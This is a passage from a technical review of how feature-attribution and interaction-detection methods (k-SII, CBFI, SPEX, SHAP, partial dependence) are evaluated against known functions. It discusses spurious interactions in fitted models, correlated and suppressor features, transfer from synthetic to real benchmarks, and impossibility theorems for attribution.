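| H-statistic | whole dataset | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.152 |

The H-statistic describes a whole dataset, so it is fairest to compare it with the averaged k-SII scores, which were perfect on every model. The H-statistic scored 15% on the neural network, not far above the 6% or so that a random ranking would score.

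The likely cause is the denominator of the H-statistic, which can give a pair an H² of 1 even when the pair has little effect on the output, as in the earlier example of 10x₁ + x₂x₃. A fitted model can contain such pairs even among irrelevant features. The real interaction in the pair scenario has an H² of only 0.14, because the product 5x₃x₄ consists mostly of main effects. The problem cannot arise on the true function, where irrelevant features have no effect. Repeating the test without the denominator would show whether this explanation is right.

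### Where spurious pairs come from

On the true functions, neither k-SII nor CBFI gave a nonzero score to any pair that does not interact. This is easier than it sounds, because the difference Δᵢⱼ for such a pair is exactly zero for every background case, so there is no sampling error to average out.

On fitted models, both methods reported spurious pairs, even in the additive scenario. The largest spurious k-SII score in that scenario averaged 0.042 standard deviations of the output for the random forest, 0.038 for XGBoost and 0.012 for the neural network. TreeSHAP-IQ gave 0.047 for the forest and 0.040 for XGBoost. TreeSHAP-IQ computes exact values, so the fitted trees must contain these interactions.

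A tree can create interactions when it approximates x₁ + x₂ in steps, although the sum has none. If the tree splits on x₂ in only one branch of an earlier split on x₁, the effect of x₂ in the tree's predictions depends on x₁.

Sampling makes the problem somewhat worse. CBFI's largest spurious scores in the additive scenario were 0.069 for the forest and 0.053 for XGBoost, both higher than the exact values. When Oh explained one forest repeatedly with new background samples, the k-SII scores of truly interacting pairs varied by about 31% of their average and the CBFI scores by 27%.

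A small spurious score can outrank a real interaction when the real one is also small. In the pair scenario, the interaction at a given input is 5(x₃ − ½)(x₄ − ½), which is close to zero whenever either feature is near its average. A spurious score of 0.03 standard deviations exceeds its magnitude in about 13% of predictions. This may be why k-SII misses some pairs in single predictions but none after averaging.

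For these methods, then, most of the spurious pairs are interactions that the fitted model invented. That conclusion does not extend to detectors that read weights. Tsang and colleagues mention that two neurons can cancel each other's interaction, as in

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂

This network is additive, so k-SII would give the pair a score of zero. But both neurons have weights of size 1 for each feature, so neural interaction detection would give the pair a score of 2. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in a trained network. Partial cancellation seems more plausible, and it would make the detector overstate an interaction.

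### Redundant or switched off

A pair's score can be correct without showing how the two features interact. Muschalik and colleagues interpret a negative score as redundancy, meaning that the features partly duplicate each other's contribution. An example from Oh shows that a negative score can also have the opposite cause.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each equally likely to be high or low. One function outputs 1 if either feature is high (OR), and another outputs 1 only if both are (AND). The table gives the average output when a method fixes some of the features at their actual values.

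| Case | Neither fixed | x₁ fixed | x₂ fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both features high | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, x₁ high and x₂ low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 for OR and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 for AND. In the OR case, x₁ is redundant because x₂ is enough on its own. In the AND case, the low value of x₂ prevents x₁ from affecting the output, which Oh calls gating.

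The other scores of x₁ are also the same in both cases, with a Shapley value of 0.125 and a single-feature k-SII score of 0.25. Only the single-feature score of x₂ differs, at 0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND, so a user can tell the two cases apart by looking at that score.

Oh tested this on fitted models, using functions whose formulas determine the correct label for x₁. CBFI labels x₁ by checking whether the remaining features reproduce at least half of the effect that x₁ loses. The table gives the share of cases each method labelled correctly.

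| Method | Extra information used | Redundant | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII or TreeSHAP-IQ | none | 0% | 0% |
| k-SII | sign of the partner's score | 99% | 75% |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | sign of the partner's score | 99% | 76% |
| k-SII | sign of all other features' total score | 89% | 73% |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | sign of all other features' total score | 73% | 78% |
| Localized CBFI | effect of all other features | 74% | 76% |

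The scores of zero exaggerate the failure. A rule that always answered "gated" would have been right about every gated case, and guessing would also have scored above zero, so a zero on both kinds of case means that the rule never produced a usable answer. The partner's sign works well, but unlike CBFI and the rules based on all other features, it requires the user to already know which feature is the partner.

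All the methods with extra information recognized about three quarters of the gated cases. Their similar results suggest a shared cause, perhaps that x₁ had too small an effect in some cases for any label to apply.

### Exact answers for the model itself

Muschalik and colleagues use the model's exact interaction values as ground truth, much as XAI-Bench does with Shapley values, whereas Oh scores methods against the true function. Their library includes 100 benchmark problems in 2,042 configurations. Some problems concern the features behind a prediction, and others concern the value of individual training cases or of models in an ensemble.

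For problems with up to 16 features, the researchers evaluated every combination of present and absent features, at most 65,536 of them, and stored the results. Larger problems need a formula for the correct scores. Some use tree models, for which exact algorithms exist. Others use a synthetic function of 30 or 50 inputs, with 30 or 150 chosen groups of inputs. The function adds a fixed amount for each group whose members are all present. A group of t members adds 1/(t − 1) of its amount to the Shapley interaction of each pair inside it, so the correct scores are easy to calculate.

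These benchmarks measure only estimation error. Estimators that fit a regression, as KernelSHAP does, were the most accurate for explaining single predictions, but those that group combinations by size did better at valuing training data, where higher-order interactions were more important. Muschalik and colleagues also found that explanations that included pairwise interactions reproduced the model's outputs much better than Shapley values alone, unless the model's interactions involved many features.

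### Interactions among hundreds of words

A 300-word review has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of words, so it is impossible to evaluate a language model on all of them. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A method that scores single words gives "never" and "fails" separate credit for making the sentence positive, although the effect comes from the two together.

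SPEX hides many sets of words and records the model's output each time. It assumes that only a few groups of words matter and chooses the sets using an error-correcting code, which lets it decode which groups have large effects. It can handle about 1,000 input features, but even 100 features require about 20,000 runs of the model.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold. It hides words at random, trains boosted trees to predict the language model's output from which words are visible, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

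Nobody knows the true interactions of a language model, so both studies take its outputs on altered texts as ground truth. They hide new random sets of words, 10,000 per text for SPEX and 1,000 for ProxySPEX, and measure how much of the variance in the outputs the explanation predicts. Because they hide each word independently with probability ½, an explanation that scores words one at a time can predict at most the additive share of this variance. Butler and colleagues found that a lasso regression on single words stopped improving as they added runs, while ProxySPEX kept improving. Its explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful by this measure.

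The measure uses texts that differ greatly from the original. In a review of 256 words, hiding words at random almost always removes between 104 and 152 of them. An interaction that matters in such fragments may not matter in the full review. The choice of altered texts also affects which method looks best. SHAP values can score below zero on this measure, but they give most weight to combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the words present, which random hiding rarely produces.

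Kang and colleagues also compared the sentences SPEX selected with those that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. The two sets tended to match, which is evidence that SPEX's explanations are plausible to people, but the model may have used other sentences.

ProxySPEX assumes that large interactions come with smaller ones among the same words. Butler and colleagues checked this hierarchy on explanations from SPEX. For the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the groups left after removing one word were also among the strongest. But a single effect that requires three words to be present produces this pattern automatically. When each word is present half the time, the effect splits into equal parts for every word, every pair and the group of three, much as a product of features with non-zero means contains main effects.

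An exclusive-or between two words has no such hierarchy, and decision trees have difficulty finding it, as Passemiers and colleagues found with random forests. Butler and colleagues tested their choice of boosted trees on a synthetic function made of terms such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which has that hierarchy. Adding an exclusive-or to the function would show what ProxySPEX misses.

The boosted trees are also a fitted model, and XGBoost learned spurious interactions even when Oh trained it on an additive function. A spurious pair from ProxySPEX could therefore come from the trees instead of the language model. Keeping only the largest interactions, about 200 in these experiments, should remove many of the weak ones. A pair can be checked directly by hiding the two words separately and together, with the rest of the text intact, and seeing whether the language model's outputs show the interaction.

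## Correlated features and suppressor variables

Most of the test functions so far have independent inputs, but features in real data usually depend on each other. For example, no twenty-year-old has thirty years of work experience. When features are correlated, different definitions of attribution can give different results even for an additive function.

### Two ways to replace a feature

SHAP can fill in absent features either by marginal replacement, which ignores the known features, or by conditional replacement, which takes them into account.

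Suppose f = x₁, and x₂ is a dummy feature. Both are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the input is (2, 1). With marginal replacement, adding x₂ never changes the average output, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. With conditional replacement, knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0 to 0.8. Adding x₂ before x₁ therefore changes the average output by 0.8, and adding it afterwards changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, 0.4, and x₁ gets the remaining 1.6.

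When features are correlated, credit for a dummy feature is therefore an error under only some definitions, so a benchmark has to specify the type of replacement before counting that credit as an error.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, give the arguments on both sides. Conditional replacement can credit a feature that has no effect on the model, and the credit for other features then depends on which unused columns the dataset contains. Their example is f = x₁ + x₃, where x₂ always equals x₃. If x₁ and x₃ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the conditional Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ at (1, 1, 1) are ½, ¼ and ¼. Removing the unused x₂ doubles the Shapley value of x₃ to ½, although the function has not changed.

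Marginal replacement avoids this problem but evaluates the model on impossible inputs, such as x₂ = 1 with x₃ = 0. It can also mislead someone who wants to change the outcome, because if x₂ causes x₃, changing x₂ in the world changes the output even though x₂'s marginal attribution is zero. Oh concludes that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

### Interaction in the data and in the function

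Conditional replacement also makes additive functions appear to contain interactions. In the example with f = x₁, the average output is 0 with neither feature known, 2 with x₁ known, 0.8 with x₂ known and 2 with both known. The difference used earlier to detect interactions is 2 − 2 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8, although the function does not use x₂. Sivill and Flach call this an interaction in the data, as opposed to an interaction in the model.

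Their method, Shapley Sets, gives one attribution to each group of interacting features instead of dividing it among them. It tests one feature against all the others together. If their joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by more than a threshold ε, it splits the others in half and repeats the test until it has found the interacting features. The number of tests grows roughly as n log n for n features.

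The feature groups depend on whether replacement is marginal or conditional. For f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ with x₁ proportional to x₂, marginal replacement puts x₁ in its own group and x₂ and x₃ in another, while conditional replacement puts all three together. Comparing the two groupings shows which features are connected only through the data.

Sivill and Flach tested the marginal version of Shapley Sets on three functions of seven independent features. Its error was zero on all three, while Shapley values had errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540. However, the benchmark defines the correct attribution for each feature as its group's total. For 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the benchmark value is 2 for each feature, so the exact Shapley values of 1 and 1 count as errors. The test does show that the algorithm found the right groups.

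A second experiment used a linear function of five features, two of them proportional to each other. The researchers trained boosted trees on data from this function, then added an exact copy of one of the proportional features and trained a new model. The error of the conditional Shapley values rose from 0.073 to 0.150, while the error of Shapley Sets barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.074. The error of the marginal values also rose, from 0.082 to 0.110. Marginal replacement assigns zero attribution to a feature the model doesn't use, so the new trees probably used the copy for some of their splits.

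With conditional replacement, the groups varied a lot with the threshold ε. This is a serious limitation for real data, where most features are at least slightly correlated and ε largely determines which of them are grouped together.

### Partial dependence on unlikely inputs

Partial dependence uses marginal replacement. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.85. Among cases where x₁ is 2, 95% have an x₂ between about 0.67 and 2.73. To calculate the curve at x₁ = 2, partial dependence combines this value with every x₂ in the data, and about 75% of those values fall outside that range. The curve at that point is therefore an average over mostly inputs that rarely occur.

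This does no harm if the function is additive, because the curves then reproduce it exactly whatever the correlation. The trouble comes from combining correlation with interaction. For f = x₁x₂ with standard normal features, both partial dependence curves are flat, so the additive share calculated from them is zero. With independent features, no other additive function could do better. But if the correlation is ρ, large values of x₁ tend to occur with large values of x₂ of the same sign, and the product behaves partly like a square. The best additive function is

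ρ + ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x₁² + x₂² − 2)

For the product of two standard normal features with correlation ρ, the best additive approximation reproduces a share 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)² of the variance, which is 97% when ρ is 0.85. With such correlation, the additive share based on partial dependence is no longer an upper limit for additive explanations. On real data, Selbæk and Hammer found that 48% of the scores of other explanation methods exceeded this share.

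### The correlation sweep

The theorem that refitting cannot improve partial dependence curves also requires independent features. Selbæk and Hammer therefore propose testing for dependence between features with the refitting gain, the percentage by which fitted coefficients raise R² on new data.

They measured this gain on their family of functions, with the interaction setting τ at 0.20 and the correlation ρ at three levels. The first row of the table shows the range over their five designs with independent features. The last column shows the true function's gain, calculated from its formula.

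| ρ | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Support vector machine | Neural network | True function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1% to 0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.4% to 0.1% | −0.3% to 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 38.0% | 59.0% | 15% |

The gain rises with correlation, except for a slight fall in the random forest at the highest correlation, but it is a poor measure of the correlation's strength. At ρ = 0.85, the gain is 3.9% for one model and 59% for another on the same data. The random forest also gives negative values when the features are independent, so an analyst has to know what is normal for each type of model.

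At ρ = 0.85, the unfitted curves reproduced the tree-based models well, with R² of 0.885 and 0.905, but reached only 0.541 for the neural network and 0.623 for the support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but have not tested, that the difference comes from how the models behave on unlikely inputs. A tree can only return values it learned from training cases, whereas the other two models extrapolate smoothly and may return values that are much too high or low.

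The true function gains from refitting for a different reason. When the features are correlated, its term x₃x₄ behaves partly like x₃², and refitting captures some of this by enlarging the existing curve for x₃. The comparison with the models is rough, because their figures are for probabilities and the calculation is for log-odds. This effect could still account for most of the gain at ρ = 0.30, but it is too small to explain the neural network's 59%, so Selbæk and Hammer's explanation may still apply.

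### Why SHAP overtakes partial dependence

With independent features, SHAP curves had an R² 0.005 lower than partial dependence. On 13 real datasets, SHAP's R² was 0.096 higher on average, and SHAP did better on 12 of the 13. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the reversal to feature dependence.

The product x₁x₂ shows how this can happen. With marginal replacement, the SHAP value of x₁ is ½(x₁x₂ − ρ), where ρ is the average output. Selbæk and Hammer turn SHAP values into a curve by averaging them over cases with similar values of x₁. Those cases come from the real data, so the averaging brings back the correlation that marginal replacement left out. The average of x₁x₂ over these cases is ρx₁², and the curve is (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1).

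| ρ | Partial dependence curves | SHAP curves | Best additive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 70% | 78% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 96% | 97% |

This cannot be the whole explanation, because accumulated local effects give the same curves as SHAP for this function, yet they beat partial dependence by only 0.011 on the real datasets, a difference that was not statistically significant.

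Selbæk and Hammer also tested whether averaging alone produced SHAP's lead. They averaged the models' predictions instead of SHAP values in the same way, then fitted coefficients to the resulting curves. These reached an R² of 0.781, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP with fitted coefficients. Averaging alone is therefore not enough to produce the lead, though it may still be necessary.

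The same figures show that fitting coefficients reduces SHAP's lead from 0.096 to 0.018. So most of the difference on real data comes from partial dependence curves being too steep or too shallow, not from their having the wrong shape. A reader who only wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature may lose little by using partial dependence.

The real datasets also differ from the synthetic ones in ways other than correlation, including number of features and interaction strength. Comparing SHAP with partial dependence along the correlation sweep would be a cleaner test. Selbæk and Hammer also excluded one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on a single model that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

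### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature that doesn't predict the target on its own but improves a model that also uses other features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in both sexes. Sex alone therefore doesn't help predict who is ill. But the marker's normal level differs between the sexes, so a model can use sex to subtract that level, which makes the marker a better predictor.

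In the simplest version, the target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and η is noise unrelated to z. The features are

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

The model f = x₁ − x₂ predicts z perfectly, although x₂ is independent of z. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the table shows the attributions for two cases in which z is 1.

| Method | x₁ = 1.7, x₂ = 0.7 | x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
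| Shapley value, marginal | 1.7 and −0.7 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Average output for cases with the same feature value | 0.94 and 0 | 0.10 and 0 |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Partial dependence, gradient times input, and integrated gradients from zero all match the marginal Shapley values here. Conditional Shapley values also credit x₂, by an amount that depends on how much information it adds to that from x₁. In the left-hand case, x₁ alone makes z = 1 very likely. In the right-hand case, x₁ alone leaves the two classes almost equally likely, and adding x₂ determines the class.

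*cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression as a form of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, such as x₁, which is caused by z and η. The causes are independent overall but become associated among cases with the same value of the collider. For example, if x₁ is 0.1, z is 1 when x₂ is −0.9 and −1 when x₂ is 1.1.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version in which the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. In the best linear classifier, the weight of x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. LIME, SHAP, partial dependence and several other methods therefore assign importance to x₂ whenever c is not zero. The methods that assign it zero importance, such as the covariance in the table, account for how the features vary together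 in the data.

They warn that ranking the features would not remove the problem, because the weight of x₂ can be more than twice that of x₁. This applies to ranking by weight, but not by typical contribution. If the weight of x₁ is 1, its contribution has a standard deviation of √(1 + s₁²), which is always larger than the standard deviation of x₂'s contribution, |c|s₁. The suppressor can still have the larger contribution in a single case, as in the right-hand column of the table.

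The 2021 study tested the problem on 100 sets of 8-by-8-pixel images. A class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and unrelated noise with a fixed pattern appeared in the upper left and upper right. Linear classifiers could use the upper right corner to cancel the noise in the upper left. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but LIME and two methods that shuffle feature values reached an AUC of only about 0.6 for finding the signal pixels. Some methods gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, which contained the signal without the patterned noise.

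The covariance method scored almost perfectly. The benchmark's design largely guaranteed this, because it counts a pixel as important if the pixel is associated with the class, and an accurate classifier's output closely follows the class.

### Whether a suppressor should get credit

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for most uses of explanations. Suppose a model relies on sex to predict a disease that is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees this may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex, or may know that it is not and reject a good model. A researcher looking for causes of the disease would be misled in the same way.

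The opposing view prioritizes faithfulness and holds that an explanation should report every feature the model uses. The model x₁ − x₂ uses x₂. If a clerk enters 0.2 instead of 0.7 for x₂, the output changes from 1 to 1.5. Someone checking the effect of data errors needs to know this, and an attribution of zero to x₂ would hide it.

Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what "using a feature" means in such cases. If the noise η increases by 0.5, both features increase by 0.5 and the output stays the same. Across the data, the output is independent of x₂. This is consistent with the clerk's example, because changing a record is a different intervention from changing the patient, and the marginal attribution describes the effect of changing the record.

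I think the demand for association is reasonable when people use explanations to learn about the target, but too strict as a general definition of importance. In exclusive-or with equally likely inputs, each input is independent of the output, so neither could count as important under this demand. Haufe and colleagues mention the hope of finding diseases that depend on complex interactions between genes. If such an interaction had no main effects, a method that met their demand would have to leave out every gene involved.

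Clark and colleagues loosen the requirement so that it includes features connected to the target "by construction", and they count the pixels of both figures in their exclusive-or task as important. They call this equivalent to the earlier definition, but when the noise is independent, each of those pixels is independent of the class. The 2021 study also acknowledges that in non-linear problems the relevant information may lie in the dependencies between features. It suggests reporting only features that both influence the model and are associated with the target, but this would still exclude the inputs of exclusive-or.

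An attribution alone also cannot show whether relying on a suppressor is harmful. *Feature salience* (2026) considers a watermark that helps an image classifier only by cancelling unwanted variation. Attributing importance to the watermark would not mean that the model had learned it as a shortcut to the class. In the two-feature example, the model still works if the noise disappears from both features, because x₁ − x₂ still equals z. But if the sensor for x₂ fails and always reads 0, the noise in x₁ remains and the predictions get worse.

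*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines a possible remedy, which is to transform the features to be uncorrelated before training the model. In the two-feature example, one such transformation replaces x₁ with x₁ − x₂. This new feature equals z, so the model needs only that feature and x₂ gets no credit. However, the clerk's error would still change the output from 1 to 1.5, because the new feature is calculated from x₂.

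## How far synthetic results carry over to real models

A wrong attribution on a known function disproves any claim that a method is faithful in general, but a correct one shows only that the method worked on that function. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that typical neural networks contain more interactions, and of higher order, than their test functions. If so, a method that fails on those functions is unlikely to do well on a network.

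A method's failure on synthetic functions suggests it will fail on real models only if those models share the cause of the failure. LIME failed to explain most of the generated functions, probably because many formulas were undefined at the altered inputs, whereas a trained network has an output for every input. A tester needs to know how similar a test function is to the real model before using a test result to predict either success or failure.

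### How much interaction real models contain

In Selbæk and Hammer's results for models trained on 13 real tabular datasets, curves built from SHAP values, with fitted coefficients, reproduced on average 86% of the variance in predictions for random forests, 84% for neural networks, 81% for gradient boosting and 78% for support vector machines. The best additive function would reproduce at least as much, so the share of variance that no additive function can reproduce averages at most 14% for random forests and at most 22% for support vector machines, with the other two models in between.

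| Function or model | Variance that no additive function reproduces |
|---|---|
| Friedman, 1991 | 7% |
| Models of 13 real tables, averages by model type | at most 14% to 22% |
| Ishigami, a = 7 and b = 0.1 | 24% |
| g-function, 8 inputs, all aᵢ = 0 | 70% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's family, independent features | 0% to 75% |
| Exclusive-or, equally likely inputs | 100% |

By this measure, the usual test functions cover the range of ordinary tabular models. However, individual models can have stronger interactions than the averages show. Molnar and colleagues, for example, found a wine-quality model with an interaction strength of 0.64. Real features are also correlated, so an additive function can reproduce some of the interaction. A model can therefore contain more interaction than the table suggests.

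The prediction scores given earlier, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.917 for the unrestricted ones, make interactions look even less important, but they can cover only the eight classification datasets, and they measure how much interactions help to predict the outcome. A model may also contain interactions that do not help, like the spurious ones that random forests learned from additive data, and an explanation has to describe those too.

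Selbæk and Hammer selected tables with many continuous features and excluded any with more than 60% binary columns, so the results do not show how much interaction there is in models of mostly binary tables. A function of one binary feature is always linear, so if all the columns are binary, any non-linearity in the model comes from interaction.

Researchers know much less about images and language. Carmichael and Scheirer offer no measurements for their claim about typical neural networks. In the digit classifier discussed earlier, the scores before softmax consisted largely of main effects and two-way interactions. For language models, explanations that included interactions between words reproduced outputs better than single-word explanations, but only on texts with about half the words hidden. Neither result shows how much of a model's output is additive on the inputs people normally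 use.

### Whether rankings carry over

A synthetic benchmark might predict which method does best on real data even if it cannot predict the size of a method's errors there. Carmichael and Scheirer tested the same methods on their generated functions and on models trained on four real datasets. The table gives the average cosine distance from the correct contributions for the real data. FICO is a dataset of credit applications, and MNIST contains images of digits.

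| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | splines | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | splines | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | |
| FICO | splines | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | |
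| FICO | neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | |
| MNIST | neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP ranked first on both the synthetic and the real data. This is weak evidence that rankings carry over, because exact Shapley values pass this benchmark on any data. The order of the other methods is more informative, and it changed with the type of model. On the Boston and FICO datasets, partial dependence did better than LIME on the spline models but worse on the neural networks. A single ranking from synthetic functions could not have predicted both results, even for one dataset.

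These models are also easier to explain than most. Carmichael and Scheirer needed to know the correct contributions, so they built each model as a sum of parts, each using only some of the features. The experiment therefore adds real feature distributions, with their correlations and categories, but does not test models that lack this structure.

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, also used both 24 synthetic datasets and four real ones, on heart disease, cervical cancer, income and credit. The synthetic datasets had two features and varied in correlation and in the share of flipped labels. They compared attributions with a ground truth only on the synthetic data. On the real data they measured properties such as stability and agreement between methods, so their results do not show whether the method that is most accurate on synthetic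 data is also the most accurate on real data.

Ayad and colleagues set the ground-truth importance of x₂ to its correlation with x₁ in half of their synthetic datasets, even though the label in those datasets depends only on x₁. At a correlation of 0.9 and without label noise, their decision tree classified every case correctly, and its built-in importance was 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. An explanation with these values would be faithful to the tree, but the benchmark would count it as wrong.

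The reversal between SHAP and partial dependence is clearer evidence that rankings can change. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the reversal to dependence between features. A ranking is more likely to carry over if the tester knows what causes it and can check for that cause in the real data.

### Making synthetic data resemble real data

A tester can narrow the gap between synthetic and real data by copying some properties of real data and controlling others, as Mamalakis and colleagues did with their temperature maps. Such data preserve the relationships between features, but the tester still decides how the output depends on those features. If the tester chooses an additive function, it will not represent a climate in which features interact, even when the inputs are realistic.

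In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues try to copy the relationship between the inputs and the output too. To study predictions of flight delays without exposing the original data, they generated a synthetic dataset with similar properties and trained a new model on it. Because this gives them no known formula, they have to obtain the reference attributions another way.

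Their reference is additive case-based reasoning, or AddCBR, which gives each feature a weight ωⱼ. For each case, it multiplies the feature values by these weights and rescales the products so that they add up to the model's prediction ŷ:

φⱼ = γ·ωⱼxⱼ, where γ = ŷ / Σ ωⱼxⱼ

This reference can be wrong even for a simple additive function. For x₁² + x₂ with zero as the reference point, each feature contributes 1 at (1, 1), so AddCBR is correct there only if the two weights are equal. At (3, 1) the contributions are 9 and 1, but equal weights give 7.5 and 2.5, so no choice of weights is correct for both cases. Islam and colleagues check their reference by deleting features and observing the effect on predictions. This can support a feature's overall importance, but it doesn't show that the feature's contribution to each case is right.

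A tester can also fit a flexible model to real data and treat that model as the true function. If there are few enough features, the tester can calculate the model's exact Shapley values. This provides real inputs and a known answer, but the tester still has to choose a definition of attribution, and the model may have missed some of the structure in the data.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

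Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that certain methods cannot answer common questions about a model, however well they do on benchmarks. One such question is how the output would change if one feature changed by up to a given amount. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval.

The main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a function is additive, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

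Two functions of a single feature illustrate the theorem. One is f = x. The other rises as 3x until x = 1 and then falls as 4 − x. Both equal 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 2 at the input, x = 2, so a complete method gives an attribution of 2 in both cases. But between x = 1 and x = 3, the first function rises and the second falls, so a user cannot tell from the attribution whether increasing x slightly from the input would raise or lower the output.

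Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. The test's specificity is the probability of recognizing one behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it, and its sensitivity is the same for the other. They prove that for any test based only on the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no such test has a better guarantee than guessing.

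The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range the user asks about, as 0 lies outside the range from 1 to 3 in the example. The set of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a suitable bend elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU neurons meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. The functions in the example have only one feature, so curvature can cause the problem without interaction.

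The guarantee concerns the worst case, and trained models might rarely come close to it. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with an average-case result. They take functions of the form axⁿ − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope. They state that the signs conflict for 25% to 50% of the functions if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1.

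This result seems to need a further condition, such as a baseline with a mean of zero, because how often the sign misleads depends heavily on the baseline. If n = 2 and the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.25a − 1. Their signs conflict when a is between ½ and 4, which is the case for 31% of the functions. With a single baseline value of 0.8, whose square of 0.64 is also in the stated range, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the signs conflict for only 2% of the functions.

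Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each example, they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the model's response. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular tasks, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

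These experiments show that the problem occurs in trained models, but not that SHAP software estimates Shapley values badly. SHAP compares an output with an average, while the tasks concern small changes around the input. SHAP could therefore score perfectly on a benchmark of Shapley values and still score poorly on these tasks.

A user can also learn more from SHAP by computing it for several inputs. In the example with two functions, raising the input from 2 to 2.1 changes the attribution from 2 to 2.1 for f = x and from 2 to 1.9 for the other function, which shows whether the output rises or falls with the input. The theorem does not rule this out because it concerns the attribution of a single case. But a user who alters the input can see the change in the model's output without SHAP.

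Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing exactly that. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, they give a test for whether moving the feature by up to δ can change the output by ε. The test never raises a false alarm, and with n evaluations it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give 92%. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features changed together, to an estimated total of roughly 20,000 for ten features.

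Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) reach a related conclusion in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by treating explanations as approximations. They show that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the model being explained. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

Under the no-free-lunch theorem for explanations, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in another, unless the model has the same form as the explanation. Let d be the smallest maximum error that a linear explanation can achieve over all inputs. Every linear explanation then has an error of at least d at some input, and it fails in any neighbourhood that includes that input. For x² between −1 and 1, the tangent at x = 1 is 2x − 1, which fits well near x = 1, but at x = −1 it gives −3 instead of 1. The best straight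 line is the constant ½, which is wrong by ½ at x = −1, 0 and 1, so d is ½.

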